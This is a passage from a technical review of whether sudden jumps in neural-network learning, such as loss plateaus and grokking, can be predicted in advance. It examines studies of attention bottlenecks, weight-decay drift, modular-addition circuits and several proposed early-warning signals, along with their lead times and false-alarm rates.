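The most detailed evidence on transformers comes from *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025). In its main task, a transformer with one layer and one attention head reads 16 numbers and outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. The first output is a copy of the first number. Every step uses a fresh batch of 256 examples, so the network cannot memorise a training set and the delay cannot be grokking.

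Early in the plateau, the network learns the easy part, which is to copy the first number, and fills much of the rest of its output with repetitions. Within about 50 steps, about 80 per cent of its outputs are the same as the output that follows. Its internal states at different positions also become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (identical directions would give 1). *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024) had earlier reported a similar partial solution in a network that fills in missing entries of a matrix. That network copied its input during the plateau and began to predict the missing values when the loss dropped.

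Gopalani and Hu tracked progress on the hard part of the summing task by measuring the share of the network's attention on the numbers it needs for each sum. This share rises from near zero to near 0.8 over the run. Between steps 50 and 150, it rises noticeably while the loss barely falls. Repetition and similarity decline over the same period.

Two further experiments tested whether attention causes the delay. Multiplying the attention on the right positions by ten from the start made the network learn sooner and lowered the peak similarity to about 0.6, while multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened the plateau. Copying the attention weights and the embedding weights (which turn tokens into vectors) from a trained network, then retraining the rest from scratch, largely removed the plateau. Copying the embeddings or the later processing layers without the attention weights left a long plateau.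 For this task, learning where to attend is evidently the bottleneck.

These interventions support treating the attention share as a precursor, because changing attention changes when the jump happens. But both the measure and the interventions require knowing the correct attention pattern, which the researchers knew from the task and saw in the trained network. Repetition and similarity can be measured without that knowledge, but the form they take varies. When Gopalani and Hu trained a network to output running totals, it seldom output the same number twice in a row but still used only a few different numbers.

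Nearly parallel states also appeared early in the training of language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the average similarity rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. The results don't link these changes to a jump in any particular ability, so they show that the same early state occurs in larger models but not that leaving it predicts anything specific.

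In *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026), freezing a network's deeper layers mid-run turned a falling loss flat, and unfreezing them made a flat loss fall. In both cases, the first layer's features continued to align with the task. Letting just one deeper layer train removed the plateau if that layer came directly after the first, but not if it was next to the output. A flat loss in such a network can mean that later layers are not yet using the features the first layer has learned.

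### What a flat loss leaves open

A flat loss by itself cannot distinguish a coming jump from a finished run or from a skill that will never form. The two-weight network shows how similar these cases can look. Weight decay of strength λ changes its equation to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − λ − a)

so a grows from a small value only if λ is less than s. Take two networks with s = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, one with λ = 0.5 and the other with λ = 1.5. After a time τ, their losses differ by less than half a per cent. The strength has nearly tripled in the first network and fallen to about a third in the second. The first is half-way to its final strength at 6.2τ, while the second never acquires the skill.

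When an experiment stops at a fixed step, a loss that is still flat may or may not have fallen later. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports plateaus on tasks in which a transformer predicts how a row of cells changes over time. As the sequences got longer, the plateau first shortened, because the network had more information, and then lengthened, because it had more to search through. On the hardest settings, the loss stayed flat for all 10,000 steps.

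The level of the loss helps distinguish an early plateau from a final one if the best possible loss is known, as it is for parity or addition. A network whose loss is flat well above that level still has something to learn, though it may never learn it. For ordinary text, nobody knows the best possible loss exactly. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a loss surface with a flat region at the start, a sharp cliff and another flat region at the end. Its two coordinates measure how strongly one attention layer attends to the previous token and how strongly the next layer searches for matches with the current one. A network's position on this surface immediately shows which plateau it is on, but finding that position requires already knowing which attention patterns to measure.

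The earlier test, which uses two copies of a checkpoint with one slightly shifted, could help when nobody knows the skill in advance, because the gap between the copies grows along the downhill direction of a saddle. In the two-weight network, the gap shrinks when the skill is fully learned or when weight decay suppresses the skill, except along directions that leave the output unchanged.

In a network with a million weights, a random shift typically has only about a thousandth of its length along the right direction. If that part grows as exp(t/τ) and the rest stays the same size, it takes about 6.9τ to become as large as the rest, twice as long as the whole wait in the first example. The copies can also drift apart because the network is memorising its training data, so a growing gap between them would not show that a useful ability is developing.

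## Grokking: slow change after the training data are fitted

A network about to grok has already fitted its training data, unlike a network near a saddle point, which still has a high training loss. The usual explanation for grokking is that many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and weight decay slowly moves the network among them until it reaches one that generalises.

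### Learning addition from a single sum

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates this with a network that has two weights and one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. The network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so it fits the example whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2. Of these solutions, only w₁ = w₂ = 1 adds other numbers correctly, and it also has the smallest weights.

Take the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)²/2 with weight decay λ, and let S be the sum of the weights and D the difference w₂ − w₁. Training changes them according to

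dS/dt = −2(S − 2) − λS

dD/dt = −λD

The example pulls the sum close to 2 within a few time units. It has no effect on the difference, which only weight decay reduces. If the weights start at −1 and 1, as in Musat's experiment, and λ is 0.01, the equations give:

| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | Output for 1 + 1 | Mean squared error on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 1.99 | 1.9 |
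| 100 | 0.63 | 1.36 | 1.99 | 0.27 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.99 | 0.005 |

The network fits its example by t = 3 but takes about a hundred times longer to learn addition. Halving λ would double the length of this slow stage. The test error falls steadily during it, without a sudden jump. A jump can appear when the score doesn't reflect partial progress, as is often the case with accuracy.

### Drift among solutions that fit

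Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that the same two stages occur for a broad class of smooth losses when weight decay is very weak. At first the network trains almost as if there were no weight decay, and it arrives at a connected set of weights that all minimise the training loss. After a time of order 1/λ, a slow drift along this set becomes noticeable. With time measured in units of 1/λ, the drift follows

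dw/dt = −Pw

where −w is the pull of weight decay and P keeps only the part of it that points along the set. The loss gradient cancels the rest, because a step off the set raises the training loss. The weights therefore shrink as fast as they can without spoiling the fit. Musat proved a similar result independently. In small networks trained on modular addition, he found that the actual updates matched this direction most closely while the networks were grokking.

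The theorem does not guarantee that the drift improves test accuracy, which depends on whether solutions with smaller weights generalise better. They did generalise better when Boursier and colleagues gave a model half the entries of a 20-by-20 table built from three underlying patterns and trained it to fill in the rest. The model fitted the given entries by about t = 1, using far more than three patterns. The extra patterns faded from about t = 100, and the model had recovered the whole table by t = 10,000.

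The theorem also doesn't cover the standard cases of grokking. It applies to regression, where the weights settle at finite values, whereas modular addition is usually a classification task. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its weights, so without weight decay the weights never settle.

Still, this drift is the closest that ordinary training comes to a slowly changing control parameter. No setting changes, but the network moves along the set at a rate of order λ, while a displacement away from the set fades at a rate equal to the curvature in that direction. If the curvature is 1 and λ is 0.001, the network recovers about a thousand times faster than it drifts, which is the separation of timescales that ecologists require. If the curvature fell towards zero somewhere along the path, recovery would slow and the usual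 warning signs could appear.

Boursier and colleagues' proof assumes that the curvature across the set stays above a fixed positive value, so recovery across the set stays fast even while test accuracy rises. Recovery along the set is slow from the start. In the two-weight example, a shift in the difference D fades at the rate λ both early and late in the plateau. An observer who tested for slow recovery would therefore find it as soon as the network had fitted its data, whether or not the network was going to generalise. As with Žunkovič and Ilievski's moving threshold, the useful quantity is how far the network has travelled, and measuring that requires knowing where the generalising solutions are.

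Weight decay is not the only possible cause of a delay. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a model with one useful feature, which gives the right answer but has a small amplitude ε, and many random features that help only on the training data. The model quickly fits the training data with the random features. Without weight decay, the strength θ of the useful feature then grows approximately as

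dθ/dt = 2εqθ(1 − θ)

where q is the share of the correct outputs that the random features can't reproduce. This is the growth law of the two-weight network near its saddle point, so high training accuracy can hide a plateau of the kind described in the previous section. With 400 training examples, q is about 0.5 for 200 random features and 0.1 for 360, which makes growth five times slower. In this model weight decay can only hinder the useful feature, which disappears altogether if λ is at least εq.

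Gning and Dohmatob also found that the random features take longer to settle the closer their number is to the number of examples. As with Hertz and Tyrcha's critical width, this slowing would show up only when runs are compared.

### How long the drift lasts

If weight decay drives the drift, the delay should be inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate η and the weight decay λ. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports this scaling across an 84-by-90 grid of the two settings. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derived a timescale of (1 − β)/(ηλ) for linear models, where β is the share of each step's movement that carries over into the next.

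*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) gives results for arithmetic modulo 97, with ten runs at each strength of weight decay. Subtracting the steps each network needed to fit its training data leaves the delay, shown here as calculated from the preprint's adjusted times:

| Weight decay λ | Runs that grokked | Mean steps to generalise | Delay after fitting, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
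| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 12,100 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2,100 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 990 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | – |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – |

The delay is close to inversely proportional to λ between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0. This relationship does not hold at λ = 2.0, where the weights were already at their final size when the network fitted its training data. Extrapolating from the middle rows gives a delay of about 500 steps at λ = 2.0, which is wrong for all ten runs.

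Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, turned the scaling into a forecast. They assume that a network generalises when V, the sum of its squared weights, has shrunk to a threshold V*. If V_fit is its value when the network fits the training data, the delay is

log(V_fit/V*)/(2κηλ)

where κ corrects for the optimiser, the exact rule that turns gradients into steps. For their one-layer transformers κ was about 0.24. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a network whose V has to halve would then need about 1,400 steps.

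They calibrated κ and V* on one combination of settings and predicted the delay in 26 runs with other settings. The average error was 17.7 per cent, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. The delay varied by about 20 per cent between runs that differed only in their seed, so the formula could hardly have been more accurate. When they froze the size of the weights or removed weight decay after the network had fitted its data, none of six runs grokked, while all three runs without either change did.

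This is a real forecast, because an observer can make it as soon as the network has fitted its data. But it requires an earlier run in which the same architecture grokked. The error in the predicted delay can be calculated only for runs that generalise, so the 17.7 per cent figure does not measure false alarms. The formula also fails on sparse parity, where Truong and colleagues found that the weights grew instead of shrinking.

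### The circuit for modular addition

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the addition table modulo 113, then examined the trained network's internals to work out how it adds.

It turns addition into rotation. For a frequency k, the network places the number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, and adding b turns it further by 2πkb/113. For every possible answer c, the network then computes

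cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which equals 1 when c is the right answer. With one frequency, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, because it lies right next to the correct one on that circle. The network therefore adds up waves of five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all peak together only at the right answer.

Several tests support this description. Waves of this form explain 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent.

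Nanda and colleagues used the same operations to define two progress measures. For restricted loss, they keep only the five key frequencies in a checkpoint's output and compute the loss of what remains. It falls once the rotation circuit can solve the task without help from memorisation. For excluded loss, they remove the key frequencies and compute the loss on the training data. It rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers and starts relying on the circuit. Applied to earlier checkpoints, the measures divide the run into three phases:

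| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network builds the circuit while test loss is flat. The loss stays high because the memorised part of the output still interferes with the circuit on unseen examples. The circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it and eventually removes the memorised part. This cleanup produces the jump. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly while the circuit forms and sharply during cleanup, as expected if weight decay drives both.

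### Measures that need the finished circuit

Restricted loss starts to improve thousands of epochs before the jump, but nobody could have computed it at the time, because Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies by examining the network after it had learned to add. They state that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. Another of their measures tracks how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, and it can be computed without knowing which ones matter. However, it rose sharply only during cleanup, when test loss was already falling.

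*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) extracted wave patterns from the weights of simple networks trained on modular addition and used them to build idealised networks. The idealised networks had substantial test accuracy even when built from checkpoints that had fitted their training data but did not yet generalise. But the same structure largely survived in networks that heavy label noise (wrong answers in the training data) had prevented from generalising. The method recovered 95.8 per cent accuracy from networks that scored 0.40 per cent. A warning sign based on this structure would therefore also appear in networks that never generalise by themselves.

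Simpler measures can give less advance warning. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, criticise Fourier-based measures as cumbersome and propose the average distance between the network's internal vectors for consecutive numbers, such as 5 and 6. This distance is easy to compute and does not require knowing the key frequencies. They report that it changes almost exactly as the test loss does, so it describes grokking well but gives little warning of it.

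Even within modular arithmetic, no single measure works best for every operation. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that a measure of how few frequencies dominate works well for addition, while multiplication calls for a measure of the balance between sine and cosine terms. An observer would therefore need to know which operation the network was learning before choosing a measure.

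### Short changes in weight decay

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, briefly changed the weight decay during the plateau and measured how much earlier or later the network generalised. This method doesn't require a description of the circuit.

In Lin and Wang's main task, parity matching, a network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 47 and decides whether they have the same parity (both even or both odd). The network has four hidden layers and trains on all 304 training examples at every step. Every 25 epochs along the plateau, Lin and Wang made ten copies, or branches, of the complete state of the run, including the optimiser's memory and the state of the random-number generator. In each branch, they raised or lowered the weight decay by between 0.05 and 0.25, restored it after 500 epochs, and let training continue.

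Under the slow-drift account, if the network's speed is proportional to weight decay, a pulse that raises λ from its normal value of 5 to 5.25 for 500 epochs should carry the network as far as 525 ordinary epochs would, so it should generalise 25 epochs early. A pulse half as strong should bring generalisation forward by half as much, and lowering the weight decay should delay it.

Lin and Wang's example run fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95 per cent test accuracy near epoch 9,600. Pulses early in the plateau shifted the jump inconsistently, and a stronger pulse could have a smaller or opposite effect. For pulses that began around epochs 5,000 to 5,500 or later, stronger increases made the jump come earlier and stronger decreases made it come later, as the account predicts. The earliest of these pulses came more than 4,000 epochs before the jump, when test accuracy was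 still at chance level.

The full study covers 70 baseline runs and 239,260 branches across parity matching, sparse parity and modular addition. The same change from disordered to ordered responses appeared in all three tasks. It also appeared when a penalty on the absolute size of the weights replaced weight decay, but in that case the responses became ordered by strength only shortly before generalisation.

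They also tested whether a pulse changed which solution the network reached. They took the weights of the baseline and of a branch when each first reached 95 per cent test accuracy, and measured the test loss at 51 points on the straight line between them. A hump in the loss means a barrier separates the two solutions along that line. Early pulses often produced a large hump, but it shrank towards zero as the pulses came later. Late pulses therefore mostly changed when the network generalised, while early ones could also change which solution it reached. In modular addition, however, the humps were already low well before the responses became ordered, so the two changes need not happen together.

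These results are consistent with a slow drift along a connected set of solutions, but parity matching does not fit the simplest version of that theory well. The drift should shrink the weights, yet for most of the plateau their overall size stayed within about 4 per cent of its value when the network fitted its training data. It began to decline steadily only around the time test loss improved. Lin and Wang suggest that updates from the loss roughly cancelled the shrinkage until then.

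The timing does not fit easily either. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 5, the timescale 1/(ηλ) is 200 epochs, so the plateau in the example run lasted about 46 times as long. In Nanda and colleagues' network, circuit formation took 8 times that timescale. Weight decay evidently influences when the parity network generalises, but something else must cause most of the delay.

### When progress measures fail to transfer

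Lin and Wang applied two older kinds of progress measure to four of the parity-matching runs. For restricted and excluded loss, they had to replace the Fourier frequencies with a pattern suited to the new task. The correct rule forms a checkerboard on the 48-by-48 grid of possible inputs, so they kept or removed the part of the network's output that matches this checkerboard.

Restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the whole plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. Both losses were measured every 25 epochs during the plateau, so the lead was two measurements. Excluded loss kept falling and rose again only around the jump.

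The other measures follow Barak and colleagues' work on sparse parity. The distance of the weights from their starting point levelled off early. The share of activity in the last hidden layer that matched the checkerboard stayed near zero until generalisation began.

Restricted loss gave only a short lead in parity matching because the rule was almost absent from the output until shortly before the jump. Lin and Wang knew the rule and could adapt the measure correctly, so a bad choice of frequencies or a misunderstanding of the task does not explain the result. The lead was longer in modular addition because the circuit contributed to the output for thousands of epochs while memorised answers obscured it. The lead that restricted loss gives therefore depends on whether a network builds its solution gradually beside the memorised one, and an observer can't assume that from experience with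 another task.

Four runs are a small sample, and a different internal measure might have found early progress. The pulse responses show that the network's state changed in the middle of the plateau. A flat progress measure therefore means only that the structure it tracks has not formed, and a jump may still follow.

### The cost of the pulses and when their results arrive

The example run alone needed 3,310 branches. If each had stopped as soon as it generalised, at about the same time as the baseline, they would have taken roughly 17 million epochs in total, about 1,800 times as many as the original run. Testing a single point takes much less training. Ten branches from epoch 5,500 would together need about 41,000 epochs, a little over four times as many as the original run.

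The delay in obtaining the result is a more serious obstacle than the compute required. A response is a shift in the time of generalisation, so a developer cannot measure it until the branches have generalised. If the branches train alongside the original run, the developer sees the ordering at about the time of the jump. The developer could pause the original and let the branches run ahead, but a single unchanged copy would then show when the jump occurs, using a tenth of the compute. The ordered responses provide evidence afterwards about when the dynamics changed, but they do not forecast the jump.

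The experiments also can't show how often the method would raise false alarms. Lin and Wang screened 1,000 parity-matching runs, of which only 177 reached at least 95 per cent test accuracy by the end of 10,000 epochs. Of these, 105 had a long enough plateau and a sharp enough rise, and the main analysis used the first 30. The other 823 runs were the natural place to look for false alarms, but a branch that never generalises has no response to measure. The modular addition runs needed no such selection, but they all grokked, so they can't show the false alarm rate either.

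A practical version would need a response that appears soon after the pulse. Lin and Wang's comparison of the directions in which the weights move offers a starting point. In three runs, they compared pulses at the onset of ordering with pulses 500 epochs earlier. The branches from the earlier pulses visibly departed from the baseline's path, while those from the later pulses largely followed it. Researchers could in principle check this within a few thousand epochs, before any branch generalises. But Lin and Wang chose the two starting points using the finished response maps, and computed the projection from data that extended to epoch 10,000. To turn the comparison into a warning, researchers would have to fix the directions and the alarm threshold in advance, and test it on runs that never generalise as well.

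## Warning signals that need no knowledge of the task

Computing restricted loss requires knowing the rule that a network is learning. Developers of large models seldom know it, so researchers have also looked for signals in what every training run provides, such as the loss, gradients, outputs and internal activations. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026), an audit of metrics for grokking, cites at least six works that propose ways to detect or diagnose it. A rise in one of these signals before the jump proves little, because most quantities in a network change early in training and grokking comes late. A useful signal also has to be absent in runs where no jump is coming.

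### Oscillations in the early loss

Every run already records the training loss, so monitoring it needs no extra measurements. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the loss over the first 400 steps can be used to predict if a network will generalise within 10,000 steps. They trained a two-layer transformer on tasks such as addition modulo 97, using a grid of learning rates and weight decays. For each run, they removed the slow trend from the loss curve and computed the variance of what was left, which measures how strongly the loss oscillates. Across the grid, this variance followed a pattern similar to that of the final test accuracy. One of their networks fitted its training data before step 300 and generalised near step 7,000, so a reliable signal at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps before generalisation.

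The grid includes runs that did not generalise, but the comparison is visual and has no alarm threshold, so it gives neither a detection rate nor a false alarm rate. Learning rate and weight decay also affect both the oscillations and the chance of generalising, so a developer who knew which settings had worked before might forecast just as well without looking at the loss. Comparing runs that differ only in their seed would show whether the oscillations improve the forecast.

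It is also unclear which runs count as failures. Notsawo and colleagues fitted a curve to the generalisation times of successful runs with different amounts of data. They considered it safe to stop any other run 1,000 steps after the time the curve predicted, so a network that would have generalised later could be mistaken for one that never would.

Notsawo and colleagues attribute the oscillations to steep directions in the loss surface, where each step overshoots and the weights bounce from side to side. The oscillations are therefore probably not a sign of critical slowing down, which would involve the surface flattening. Their standard runs also used all the training data at every step, so there was no gradient noise to drive the fluctuations. Similar spikes recurred throughout training, even after the network had generalised. When they weakened the spikes by limiting the size of the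 gradient, the network still generalised, but later.

### Swapping two training steps

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, proposes a signal that takes more computation. Two copies of a checkpoint each take two training steps, one on batch A and then batch B, the other on B and then A. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the lengths of the first steps:

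D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖/(‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB stands for the weights after A and then B, and g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point. If the gradients are the same everywhere, the order of A and B makes no difference and D is zero. Xu uses the defect to measure curvature without computing second derivatives.

The alarm goes off when the median of several such measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value (the median of the first three measurement points). Each sample requires four gradient computations. With five samples every 100 to 500 steps, as in Xu's later experiments, monitoring adds roughly 4 to 20 per cent to the training computation if batches are the usual size.

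Because of the division by the step lengths, the defect also depends on the size of the gradients. Suppose there is a single weight w, and the losses on the two batches are parabolas with the same curvature and with minima at −0.1 and 0.1. The curvature then cancels out, which leaves

D = 0.2/|w² − 0.01|

The defect rises from 0.05 at w = 2 to 0.83 at w = 0.5 only because the gradients shrink as the weight approaches the minima. A network that has just fitted its training data also has small gradients, so part of the rise in its defect may come from fitting the data rather than from approaching generalisation.

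Xu trained transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97, with three seeds each. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b² grokked after an average of 1,900 to 3,400 steps, depending on the operation. In all 12 of these runs, the alarm came between 600 and 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90 per cent. The networks trained on a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab never generalised, yet their defect also rose to between 30 and 50 times its early value, well past the tenfold threshold. Xu also found comparable growth in networks that failed to generalise because they had no weight decay.

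The final values separate the operations. The defect rose at least 513-fold in the runs that grokked and at most 47-fold in the operations that never did. But Xu points out that the curves overlap early on, so the difference is visible only afterwards. A higher threshold would not solve this either, because the peak depends on the learning rate. The defect reached about 10,000 at the lowest rate and only 20 to 60 at the highest, so a threshold that suits one rate could miss every jump at another. Xu concludes that the defect can show that the loss surface is reorganising but not whether grokking will follow.

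If the defect helped cause the jump, increasing it should make the jump happen earlier. In modular arithmetic, Xu repeatedly pushed the weights along the direction in which the two copies differ, but all 27 runs generalised at about the usual time. Restricting training to the 16 main directions of the weights' path prevented grokking, but so did restricting it to 16 random directions.

Results on other tasks vary. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), Xu tested SCAN, where a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and Dyck, where it tracks how deeply brackets are nested. A single large push shortened the time to generalise on Dyck from about 2,900 to 1,500 steps. On SCAN, the same kind of push stopped the network from generalising within the allotted steps.

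### Lead times that a clock could match

The SCAN and Dyck experiments are the basis for a stronger claim about lead times. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and the alarm came first in 11 of them. In the twelfth it never went off. Across those 11 runs, Xu fitted the formula

lead time = 0.149 × (generalisation time)^1.18

with R² = 0.990. The exponent was 1.13 on Dyck and 1.27 in modular arithmetic. Xu takes exponents above 1 to mean that the signal is most useful when training is slow, since the alarm then comes within the first 3 to 5 per cent of the run.

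An alarm that always goes off at the same step can produce an exponent above 1. If that step is c, the lead time is the generalisation time minus c. In longer runs, c is a smaller share of the generalisation time, so the lead time grows more than proportionally with the generalisation time. Raising an alarm at step 1,000 of each of the 11 SCAN runs, without looking at the network, would give an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985. Xu's alarms came between steps 700 and 3,000, while generalisation came between steps 1,700 and 115,000.

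For runs longer than about 39,000 steps, the formula also predicts a lead time longer than the run itself, which is impossible. For the slowest SCAN run, which generalised at step 115,000, it predicts a lead time of about 140,000 steps.

The alarm also doesn't predict when the jump will come. In two SCAN runs with the same settings and different seeds, the alarm came at step 1,500, but one network generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. In three Dyck runs with identical settings, the alarm came at step 200, no later than the third measurement, and the networks generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

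These lead times depend heavily on how the jump is defined. In the Dyck figures, it is the first time test accuracy reached 98 per cent in three successive evaluations. When Xu instead used the first step with at least 95 per cent accuracy, the same seeds and settings gave generalisation times of 600, 1,400 and 1,000 steps, and the mean lead time fell from about 4,700 steps to 800. For most of the longer lead time, test accuracy would already have shown that the network was generalising.

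Xu reports no false positives on SCAN and Dyck, but this refers to the fact that none of six control runs without weight decay grokked. Measuring the false alarm rate requires counting the control runs in which the alarm went off. Even if it had not gone off in any of the six, the true rate could still be as high as 39 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

### Outputs that stop following a simple pattern

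In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report both detection and false alarm rates. At every training step, they record the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer for each of the same 100 training examples. They summarise these 100 values by 19 quantiles. Within a window of several hundred steps, they fit a linear rule that predicts each set of quantiles from the ones before it.

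The signal is the residual, the relative error left when a simplified version of this rule reconstructs the whole window. It is small while the outputs change regularly, for instance by approaching a fixed value exponentially, and large when the pattern of change shifts. The method uses the correct answers to training examples, which any supervised run has, but no theory of how the network finds them. The extra computation at each step is one forward pass on 100 examples, without gradients.

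They tested it on modular addition with 17 runs from fresh seeds, of which 5 grokked and 12 did not. They compared the residual with each run's own baseline and measured the lead time up to the step at which test accuracy passed 99 per cent:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 times the baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
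| More than 10 times, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| More than 20 times, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | – |

Wang and colleagues chose the middle rule, which raised ten alarms, four of them correct. Ten alarms scattered at random over the 17 runs would catch at least four of the five grokking runs 28 per cent of the time, so this test alone is not enough to show that the rule beats chance. The lead time is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. On an earlier set of seeds, the same rule rarely raised an alarm and detected none of the jumps.

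False alarms would be a bigger problem where jumps are rare. If only one run in 20 grokked and the two rates stayed the same, about 8 per cent of alarms would be correct.

Wang and colleagues also report a much better result for ranking runs by the residual. In about 93 per cent of pairs with one run that grokked and one that did not, the one that grokked scored higher. The alarms in the table cannot come from the same ranking, because a detector with those rates could rank at most 80 per cent of pairs correctly. A likely reason is that an alarm counts only if it comes before the jump, while a ranking of whole runs can also use what happens during the jump. The choice of score also matters. On another set of 22 runs, ranking by the highest residual got 41 per cent of pairs right, which is worse than guessing.

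The overall size of the weights did far better on those 22 runs, at 98 per cent. But the experiments used five strengths of weight decay, which directly affects the size of the weights, so much of this result may reflect a setting that the developer knew before training began. When used as an alarm during training, the size of the weights detected none of the jumps. The residual, with a threshold chosen by the same procedure, detected three quarters of them, a median of about 270 steps in advance.

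The researchers present the residual as a way to find periods that deserve closer inspection, not as a universal predictor. The alarms gave shorter lead times on modular multiplication and failed in some variants of addition. When the researchers halved the learning rate after each alarm, the networks did not reliably generalise sooner, and one run in ten failed.

### Signals from internal activations

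Other signals come from how a layer represents its inputs. In *Feature Lottery?*, Yang (2026) treats the activations for different inputs as a cloud of points and attaches a probe that describes the cloud as several round groups of equal width. The probe learns from the activations but does not influence the network. Its precision β is one divided by the variance within each group.

If all the group centres start at the middle of the cloud, they separate only when β exceeds

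β_c = 1/λ

where λ is the cloud's variance along its longest direction. With λ = 4, for example, the centres stay together until β reaches 0.25, which is when the groups become narrower than the cloud. Yang uses the ratio β/β_c to track when separate groups can form. It requires no labels, and its main costs are the small probe and the variance calculation.

Near the threshold, the separation ε of the centres follows

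dε/dt = (β − β_c)ε − αε³

plus noise, where α is a positive constant. This is the equation for a valley that flattens in a continuous transition, so the theory does predict critical slowing down. But the slowing happens in the probe, and in grokking it comes far too early. The ratio passed 1 within about 40 steps on modular arithmetic. Yang reports that by step 100 it had already placed the network in the phase that leads to grokking, about 8,400 steps before test accuracy moved.

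Yang's theory implies that the ratio also passes 1 in runs that never generalise, which would leave such a long lead time with little value. Passing 1 means only that separate groups can form, and weight decay then determines how long they take to do so. Across six strengths of weight decay, the waiting time was proportional to λ^(−1.23), where λ now stands for weight decay, so doubling the weight decay more than halved the wait. None of three runs without weight decay completed the transition. A developer would learn more about the timing from the weight decay than from when the ratio passed 1.

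The ratio may be better suited to detecting damage in progress. Yang tested it on DINO, a method for training image networks without labels, in which the network can collapse into producing nearly the same representation for every image. When the collapse was gradual, the ratio responded eight epochs before a measure of how well the images clustered by class did. When Yang deliberately disturbed a run, the ratio responded within one batch, while the change in training loss was still indistinguishable from noise.

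Yang also forecast how individual features would develop in a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a language model's activations into many separate features. Some features respond mostly to one part of speech, such as nouns, and Yang ranked the features by this purity after 5 per cent of training. The top tenth later reached an average purity of 0.82, against 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 by chance. The ranking uses labels for the parts of speech, and it predicts which features will end up pure, but not whether or when an ability will appear.

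Chou and colleagues use measures that require labels for the right answers but no knowledge of the rule behind them. They split a network into its last layer and everything before it, then train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations just before the last layer. The probe shows how well those activations could support the right answers. If it does better on held-out examples than the network itself, the network has useful features that its last layer fails to use. The method requires one small training run per checkpoint.

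A second signal, the critical dimension, measures how well the activations separate the classes. The researchers project the activations onto random sets of directions and check whether flat boundaries can still separate the classes. The critical dimension is the smallest number of directions for which they can at least half the time. A lower value means the separation is more robust.

Chou and colleagues find that these representations improve gradually before grokking, but the test score doesn't show it because the last layer fits the training data too closely. Their measures can also identify a misleading case of delayed generalisation. In one known example with handwritten digits, they trace the delay to an unusual training setup that first damages the representations, so the later rise in test accuracy is partly a recovery from that damage. An alarm based on the test score would not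 distinguish this case from one in which the representations had been improving all along. They describe their measures as diagnostic, and using them as an alarm would still require choosing a threshold for the gradual improvement.

### Whether recovery slows before the jump

None of these signals measures recovery time directly. The closest experiment is a disturbance test by Wang and colleagues. They applied the same small random changes to the weights during periods of high and low residual, then measured how far the network strayed shortly afterwards:

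| Size of the disturbance | Deviation at high residual | Deviation at low residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.107 | 0.034 |
| 1% | 0.090 | 0.029 |

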